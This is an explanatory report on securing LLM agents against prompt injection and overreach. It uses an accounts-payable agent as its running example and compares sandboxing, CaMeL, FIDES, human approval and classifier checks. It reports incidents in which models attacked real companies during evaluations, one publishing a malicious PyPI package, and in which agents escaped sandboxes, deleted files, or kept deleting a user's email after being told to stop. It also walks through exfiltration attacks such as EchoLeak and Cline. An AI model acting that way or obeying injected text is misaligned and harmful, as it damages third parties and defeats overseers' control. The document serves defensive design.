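In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website's domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

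Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. The third model, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

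The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' test environments more rigorously.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The research model's case supports this, since its attack ended once it dropped its mistaken belief. Opus 4.7 fits the description poorly because it carried on after its reasoning had corrected the mistake. Mythos 5 is somewhere in between, and Anthropic concedes that the lengths it went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed about its environment. Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better. One incident per model can't establish that, and AISI's results for Mythos 5, which is newer than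 Opus 4.7, are evidence against it.

An accounts-payable agent could make the same mistake, treating real payments as tests, if the vendor left the line "this is a test environment" in the system prompt after launch. Testing the agent on an account with no money in it would be much safer than stating in the prompt whether the money is real.

### What the cases share, and where they happened

All of these agents were working on their assigned tasks, and most had run into an obstacle. ExploitGym contained tasks that may have no solution, two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets, and the Medicare portal rejected a request. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. An accounts-payable agent runs into an obstacle whenever a lookup fails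 or a clerk is away, so it needs an acceptable way to give up and report the problem.

The boundaries also depended on assumptions that nobody had tested thoroughly. Lemkin relied on an instruction, Anthropic on a network setting it believed was in place, and OpenAI on a package service that turned out to offer a way out.

Only the Replit deletion happened to a customer in ordinary use. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases come from security tests in which the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual misuse filters. The Medicare case also happened during an internal evaluation, but the task was ordinary research, and it is unclear which safeguards were on. None of these cases measures how often deployed agents misbehave. Incidents occurred in 10 of 122 runs at AISI and 6 of 141,006 in Anthropic's review, but the two organisations counted different things and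 used very different set-ups.

The public record is also incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and according to Nolan (2026) the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that running a model with the harness and system prompt of its Codex product could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate for the same model with a plainer prompt. A vendor that reaches the model through an API writes its own prompt and harness, so it can't assume that its agent has the same protection.

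## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

A designer can't yet count on a model to recognise every injected instruction or to stay inside its task. It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to build the rest of the system so that the failure does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Following this rule makes an agent less general. General-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, according to the paper, which therefore looks at which narrower agents can still do useful work. The accounts-payable agent is already narrow, so it is a good candidate for this approach.

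### Private data, untrusted text and outward actions

The first step is to list what the agent can read, who can write to those sources, and what the agent can change or send. The combination to look for is the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that the third is very hard to remove because any tool that can make a web request provides it. A single tool can also supply all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

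Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session, without resetting its context, must not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

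Meta's wording is broader than Willison's and covers the forged-invoice attack, which steals no data. A payment changes state in a sensitive system, so the accounts-payable agent has [A], [B] and [C]. Under Meta's rule, the agent in its present form can't make payments without supervision.

Meta gives examples of how to drop one property. An email assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant could open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. This restriction would have blocked the ShadowLeak attack. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate when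 it gains that access.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that such configurations either limit what the agent can do or shift the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes much of this. It warns that users may blindly confirm a warning, that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that background processes will be hard to fit into the rule. Session boundaries are also a weak point, since a new session helps only if nothing untrusted carries over, for example through a memory file.

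The accounts-payable agent has to read strangers' invoices and pay them, so dropping a property outright would make it useless. The alternative is to split the work between a component that reads the email but can't pay and another that pays without ever reading it.

### Credentials, networks and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Limiting what a credential permits therefore matters as much as keeping it secret. For the accounts-payable agent, the mail credential should allow it to read one mailbox but not send mail, and the purchase-order credential should be read-only.

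Broad credentials can increase the damage from an attack on an agent, as happened with the coding tool Cline. According to AgentWiki, an attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI bot processed while sorting incoming reports. The attack moved from the bot's workflow to the credentials for publishing Cline's package, which aren't needed to sort bug reports, and ended in a malicious release.

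The same principle applies to tools. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections. Before the agent started work, a model removed every tool that the user's request didn't seem to need. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. Some injections can still succeed because an attacker can misuse a tool that the task requires.

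A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, in which the agent's code runs. It can prevent that code from reaching the host's other files and processes, credentials that weren't placed in the sandbox, and network destinations that aren't on an approved list. Meta recommends running a research agent's browser in a sandbox with no preloaded session data, so a hostile page can't use accounts the user is already logged in to.

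A sandbox can't separate safe from harmful material passing through a permitted opening. EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft domain on the approved list, and OpenAI's test agents got out through a package service they were allowed to use. Willison relays another case from the security firm PromptArmor, in which a web page with an injection in one-pixel type made Google's programming environment Antigravity collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by using its browser tool to open the attacker's address on webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address that records incoming requests. According to PromptArmor, webhook.site was on the tool's default list of approved sites.

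The accounts-payable agent needs to reach only the mail server, the purchase-order database and the payment service. It doesn't need a browser or the ability to run its own code. Restricting it to what it needs would prevent a hostile email from making it upload data to an unknown server, but wouldn't prevent a wrongful payment, because the agent is allowed to use the payment service.

The 5,000-euro check is safer outside the harness, where a backdoored package like the LiteLLM releases can't tamper with it. If a separate payment service held the bank credential and enforced the limit, a compromised harness could make only the payments that the service permits.

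### Keeping the email away from the model that plans

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a variable name for it, so the privileged model can have a summary sent to a colleague without seeing the text.

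This protects the choice of actions (the control flow) but not the values that go into those actions (the data flow). If the quarantined model copies an attacker's account number out of an email, a correctly chosen payment call will send money to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues addressed both problems in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its working parts, which operate in this order:

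1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools may run, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter executes the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and asks for a result in a set format, such as an email address.
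4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a meeting time to that address. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a false address, and the plan would still run as written. Only a policy can therefore stop the message, such as one that forbids direct messages to a recipient taken from untrusted text. Another of their policies forbids money transfers whose recipient or amount comes from such text.

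*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the control-flow guarantee depends on giving the quarantined model no control over the plan. Under that condition, the system can execute only calls that the privileged model planned before it had any information from the environment. Untrusted data may still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to pay when the amounts match and otherwise hold, an email can influence which of the two happens but can't add a third option.

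### What CaMeL blocks, and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran it. One of the paper's authors also worked on CaMeL, but the result is the one expected from CaMeL's design.

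The models behind this average differ widely. GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6% to 0.4%. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 was already at zero and Claude Fable 5 at 1.5%, so this benchmark can barely show a benefit for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed and adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. The better argument for CaMeL is that its control-flow protection doesn't depend on how the attack is worded.

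*The Framing Gap* (2026) offers some support for that on a small agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. With SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injections, the agent still leaked the secret in 32.5% of attacks that reframed the malicious request. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader, the core of CaMeL without its full interpreter, stopped the leak because the reader never had access to the secret.

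CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but it was still 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Developers must also document the format of every tool's output beforehand, because the privileged model has to write code for results it never sees.

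These experiments ran CaMeL without any policies on data flow, so they tested only the protection of the plan. They also showed that a system can leak data when agents delegate, even if each agent is secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a new plan that included the email to the outsider.

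Their solution gives each request two compartments, one for trusted instructions and one for values hidden from the receiving agent's planner. The interpreter blocks all tool output from the first compartment. With this change, no attack succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. A vendor that splits an accounts-payable agent into an invoice agent and a payment agent would need the same separation, or it could recreate the injection problem inside its own product.

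### Labels on an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, an older idea from computer security in which software tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) applies this idea to an agent that still decides each step as it goes.

FIDES labels each piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). A result computed from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them. The same rule applies to the model's context. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the context counts as untrusted, and so does every tool call that follows. One policy permits consequential calls only from a trusted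 context, and another permits an outgoing message only if all its recipients may read everything in it.

In a plain agent, this would block nearly everything after the first email. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable whenever showing it would make the context less trusted. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents.

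Costa and colleagues compared these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The injection counts below cover all four of the benchmark's simulated workplaces and exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The completion rates cover only the banking tasks, without attacks.

| Design | Successful injections, no policy checks | Successful injections, with policy checks | Banking tasks completed, no policy checks | Banking tasks completed, with policy checks |
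|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 0 | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| All tool results hidden in variables | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 65.0% | 52.5% |

With hiding and labelling alone, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could choose to open a variable and carry on. The policy check stopped them, but it also removed most of the plain agent's usefulness on banking tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, made better use of the variables. FIDES with policy checks completed 16% more tasks overall with o1 than the plain agent did.

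The zeros are partly due to the set-up, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that some AgentDojo attack uses. A company has no list of which fields in its own data attackers will use, and a wrong label makes the check useless. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes a similar point about insiders and mislabelled sources, where the decision depends on a classifier's judgement.

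Clean labels don't make an action sensible either. In one banking task, the agent was told to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's description because it was untrusted. GPT-4o judged the transaction suspicious by its size and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy because the agent had acted only on trusted data.

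Work from 2026 mostly strengthens the guarantees. FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for agents and a proof that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software translates the plan into a model of all its possible paths and tests rules such as "if a ticket is open, it is eventually closed", which a check on single calls can't express. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

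### When the next step depends on the text

A fixed plan suits a task whose steps are known in advance. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 41 defences published up to October 2025 and concluded that 34 could not, on their own, handle tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds. They place CaMeL among those 34 and FIDES among the other seven.

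They also argue that the usual benchmarks make defences that shut out context look better than they are, because the tasks rarely need that context. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks and found that about a fifth depend on data, which broadly supports this argument. In banking, however, 7 of the 16 tasks do, which helps to explain the poor completion rates there.

One reply is to have the privileged model write more branches into the plan, such as one each for an invoice that matches its order, exceeds it or has no order. This works for routine business but fails when a case arises that nobody foresaw.

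FIDES can also restrict the isolated model to a yes or no answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create the event. The isolated model tells the planner only whether a request exists. If it does, the planner has the isolated model extract the details into a variable, then passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An attacker can make the yes or no answer wrong, but the answer is too short to contain an instruction. The protection weakens if the planner asks many such questions, since the attacker can choose one more bit with each answer. Costa and colleagues did not include constrained answers in their AgentDojo runs, so the benchmark provides no evidence of how well this method works in practice.

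Neither reply covers a task such as "read this file and do what it says". Here the user gives the text authority, and anyone who can edit the file can use that authority. FIDES blocked many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason, and Costa and colleagues count those as intended failures. That seems right to me only in the sense that a designer must choose whether to allow such tasks, because no label can show which of the file's instructions the user would have endorsed.

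### The accounts-payable agent rebuilt

Every supplier email calls for the same procedure, so the vendor doesn't need a model to write a new plan each time. It can write the plan once, review it and keep it fixed:

```
email   = read_email(message_id)
invoice = reader(email, [order_number, invoice_number, amount])
order   = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)

if order.delivered and invoice.amount == order.amount_due:
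    request_payment(order.supplier_id, order.amount_due)
else:
    hold_for_clerk(email)
```

The rest of the system supports those few lines:

1. The reader is a quarantined model with no tools and no network access. It fills in three fields, and anything that doesn't fit the format goes to the clerk.
2. The order lookup uses a read-only credential.
3. The payment service runs separately and takes the bank account from the supplier register. Neither the reader nor the program can edit that register.
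4. The payment service adds up all payments against an order and refuses to exceed the amount due. It applies the 5,000-euro limit to the whole invoice and also caps the total for each day.
5. The sandbox permits connections to the mail server, the order database and the payment service, and to nothing else.

Strict labelling would block even this design. The order number comes from an untrusted email, so everything the lookup returns also counts as untrusted, including the supplier and the amount due. A rule against paying recipients taken from untrusted data would then block every payment. The vendor has to make a deliberate exception that lets the email select an order but treats the order's contents as trusted, because the manufacturer's own staff wrote them. This is reasonable because the attacker can choose only among existing orders. The exception belongs in the policy, where an auditor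 can see it.

The forged email for 4,900 euros now fails. The reader may detect the new bank details, but there is no field for them and no later step uses them. If the order is genuine and the goods have arrived, the real supplier is paid, perhaps earlier than planned. The agent also can't split a 9,000-euro invoice to avoid the clerk, because the program has no step for splitting invoices and the payment service would add the two halves together.

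A false amount in a well-formed invoice can still get through. Suppose a repair order allows up to 4,000 euros, and the vendor has relaxed the exact match so that the agent can pay any invoice up to that amount. The supplier does 1,500 euros' worth of work and bills 3,900. The invoice passes because the order exists, the account is correct and the sum is under both limits. An injected sentence could also make the reader report 3,900 from an invoice for 1,500. Wang and colleagues call this parameter manipulation. None of the eight defences they tested, which did not include CaMeL or FIDES, handled it well, because the agent calls the right tool with a wrong value. The remedy is to check the amount against an independent record of the hours worked, or to have a clerk who knows the job review it.

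Other attacks target whatever the system trusts. An employee who can create orders can create a false one. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to change the supplier register gets every later payment to that supplier. A backdoored package inside the payment service would bypass the entire design.

An attacker can also target the clerk. If the reader summarises each held invoice, the attacker's email can influence that summary, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated model can still produce a misleading one. Showing the clerk the order record beside the original email would be safer. An attacker could also send thousands of invoices that fail the match and bury the genuine ones in the queue. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences protected against attacks on availability.

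## Deciding which actions wait for a person

The rebuilt accounts-payable agent sends a clerk every invoice it can't match, and the company relies on the clerk to catch the bad ones. Human approval, like a filter, is a security measure with an error rate. The clerk will approve some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and the company needs an estimate of both rates to judge how useful the approval step is. It also has to choose which actions to hold for approval, because people tend to review less carefully as requests pile up.

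### What the government agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies make these requests about human approval:

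- System designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
- Organisations classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.
- A person approves every high-impact action beforehand. The examples include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records.
- Requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.
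- Somebody is clearly responsible for the system's errors.

The agencies also want live monitoring, logs the agent can't write to, a way to return to an earlier version of the agent, rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and tested incident procedures.

They don't define "high impact" or set a standard for how reliably the approver must catch bad requests. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would exclude an agent that pays suppliers. In one of their own scenarios, a procurement agent has overly broad access, and an attacker takes over a minor tool, approves payments under the agent's identity, and leaves logs that look legitimate.

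### Sorting the actions

The agencies leave the sorting to each organisation. It can start from a list of every tool call the agent could make, including the arguments, since one payment tool covers both a 40-euro invoice and a 40,000-euro one. For each entry, the vendor and the company answer four questions:

1. Can the company undo the action by itself, and for how long?
2. How much could it lose if the action is wrong and the agent repeats it until somebody notices?
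3. What data would the action expose, and to whom?
4. Does it affect anyone outside the company?

An agent can act without approval if the company can undo the action, it costs little and its effects stay inside the company. An action that the company can't undo should wait for a person's approval if it could also cause a large loss, expose confidential data or commit the company to something new. Small, routine actions that are hard to undo can run without approval within set limits. If the agent never needs an action, removing the tool that performs it is safer than relying on a person to refuse it every time.

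| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | Data exposed | Reach outside | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | None outside | None | Run and log |
| Put an invoice on hold | Yes | A late fee | None | Supplier waits | Run and log |
| Pay a matching invoice up to 5,000 euros | Only before the bank sends it | 5,000 euros per invoice, up to the daily cap | Payment reference | Supplier | Run after a delay, within the cap |
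| Pay a larger or unmatched invoice | Only before the bank sends it | The full amount | Payment reference | Supplier | Wait for a clerk |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The entry, but not payments already sent | Every later payment | None | Supplier | No tool; a clerk phones the supplier |
| Email order records to an outsider | No | Hard to estimate | Prices and supplier data | Anyone | No tool |

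Sorting actions has to take account of what each one makes possible later. Changing bank details, for example, looks harmless if only the edit is considered, because it takes seconds to reverse. The payment service should then apply the rules to the actual amount and order number, so that text in an email can't move an action into another category.

### Why approving everything fails

The company could instead make the clerk approve every tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, which some users prefer to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but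 approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Restricting the agent can remove many of these requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that prompts the user only when a command tries to reach something outside it. *Claude Code sandboxing*, an unofficial summary of the post, reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure doesn't show whether users reviewed the remaining prompts any better.

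Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates do not by themselves show that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

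In a more informative experiment, described in the second post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Developers might also be more careful with their own code than these testers were in a test environment, where none of their own projects were at risk. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, so it has an interest in this result.

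Human reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But the session was short and more than a third of the requests were overreach, so participants had little chance to grow used to harmless ones. Some of the overreach was also mild. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

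A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreach those rules sent back to them. In total, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. This gives some support to the agencies' advice that designers should decide what needs approval, although Yan didn't test rules written by designers.

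Even a careful reviewer can wrongly approve an action if the request leaves out an important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Injected text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

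Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests like this, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
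| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the consequence screen and the log was 7.9 percentage points and its interval included zero. The researchers did not preregister the analysis. The consequence screen gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

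For a held invoice, the clerk's screen could show that paying it would bring the total paid for the order to 7,800 euros, when only 4,000 euros of work was approved. Those figures should come from the payment service and the order database, not from the agent's summary.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another model decide whether each action may proceed. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic gives the sequence:

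1. Read-only tools run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo.
2. For other actions, a fast classifier gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is present, the process ends.

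The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might bias the classifier toward approval, and tool results because they might contain a prompt injection.

The full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's wishes, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

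The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that went unnoticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

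The later experiment compares the classifier with less careful review. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After improvements, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

An outside test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced far worse results. The testers wrote deliberately ambiguous requests for four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job or deleting old branches, and used Claude Opus with human checks to label the 253 resulting actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the rest. For actions that reached the classifier, the rates were 70.3% and 31.9%. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier,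 so the list of exempt actions caused nearly half of the failures. These requests were much harder than ordinary traffic, and other judges might disagree about what an ambiguous request permits. Still, a vendor can't assume its own miss rate will be near 17%.

The design would also need major changes for the accounts-payable agent. An email starts each run, so no user message shows what the company has authorised. The classifier would receive a call to pay 4,900 euros to an account, but no information about where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this weakness in order to keep injected text away from the classifier.

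### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the company receives 200 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 50 harmful requests in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 20 through, about one every 12 or 13 working days. The table compares this reviewer with the published classifier rates. It assumes the reviewer's false alarm rate is 5.9%, the share of required actions that Yan's participants failed to let through.

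| Check | Harmful actions carried out per year | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 60% | 20 | about 12 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 43 | not reported |
| Classifier that misses 17% and wrongly blocks 0.4% | 8 or 9 | 0.8 |
| Classifier that misses 5.7% and wrongly blocks 0.4% | about 3 | 0.8 |
| Classifier at the outside test's rates, 81.0% and 19.8% | 40 or 41 | about 40 |

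The classifier is clearly better at Anthropic's rates and much worse at the outside test's rates, so the choice depends on measurements from the company's own requests. If a harmful request typically costs 4,900 euros, neither check is good enough alone, because even 8.5 misses a year would cost about 42,000 euros. The company would gain more from controls that prevent such requests, such as using the bank account listed in the supplier register.

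Reviewing 200 requests at 33 seconds each would take the clerk about 1 hour and 50 minutes a day. With only one harmful request a week, the clerk would also have little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Combining the classifier and the clerk can help or hurt, depending on the order. If the clerk can release anything the classifier blocks and still catches 60% of harmful requests, the pair catches 0.83 × 0.60, or about 50%, which is worse than either alone. Similarly, in Yan's study, a model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. The clerk may catch more than 60% here, though, because seeing only about one blocked request a day would leave time to phone a supplier or check a delivery note.

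The clerk could instead review everything the classifier allows. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 0.17 × 0.40, or 6.8%. But the clerk would again have to review nearly all 200 requests, and the errors probably aren't independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%.

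Fixed rules should therefore determine which few of the accounts-payable agent's payments wait for the clerk, who should have enough time and independent records to investigate each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues for sending a reviewer five requests a day instead of five hundred, though its evidence comes from modelling rather than observing reviewers.

### Controls on payments that nobody approves first

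A daily spending cap limits the loss even if nobody reviews the requests. The most an attacker can take is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. If the cap is 20,000 euros and someone checks the bank account every five working days, an attacker could take 100,000 euros. An attacker who stays below the cap may also go unnoticed for longer. If the cap is too low, ordinary invoices go back to the clerk.

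The payment service could hold each day's payments until the next morning and list them for the clerk, who can cancel any that look wrong. The delay doesn't help if nobody reads the list, for instance over a holiday. A list of 200 similar lines also recreates the original review problem, so the exceptions should come first, such as payments to suppliers whose bank details changed in the past month.

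The company can make some actions reversible, for example by having the agent prepare a payment without sending it. But an action may stop being reversible once it affects somebody else. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and then couldn't undo the removal. Similarly, returning the accounts-payable agent to last month's version would restore its settings but wouldn't recover any money it had already sent.

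Log review finds problems only after the agent has acted, and random samples find few of them. If the clerk checks 10 of the day's 200 payments and spots 60% of the bad ones among those 10, any given harmful payment has a 3% chance of being discovered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents' own logs tend to be long and repetitive. Comparing every payment with the supplier register and the bank statement would be more useful, and ordinary software can do it. The comparison will still miss an inflated invoice that agrees with all the records.

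The last control is a way to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A stop procedure therefore can't depend on the model following an instruction. The accounts-payable agent's stop procedure should revoke the payment credential, cancel queued payments and prevent new emails from starting runs. If the payment service checks permissions only at start-up, the agent could continue on an old authorisation even after the credential is revoked.

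The company can find such faults by stopping the agent during a drill and measuring how long payments keep going out. The drill should include the person on duty, who needs the authority to halt genuine payments too.

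## Testing an agent against prompt injection, and what training and filters achieve

A spending cap in the payment service limits losses no matter what an email contains, whereas training and filters only make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction. Nobody can work out from their design how much less likely, so a vendor that relies on them has to attack its own agent and count how often the attacks succeed.

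Most vendors will need training and filters anyway. The rebuilt accounts-payable agent still depends on a model to read the amount from each invoice, and an assistant that answers email on any subject can't follow a plan written in advance.

### Training a model to rank its sources

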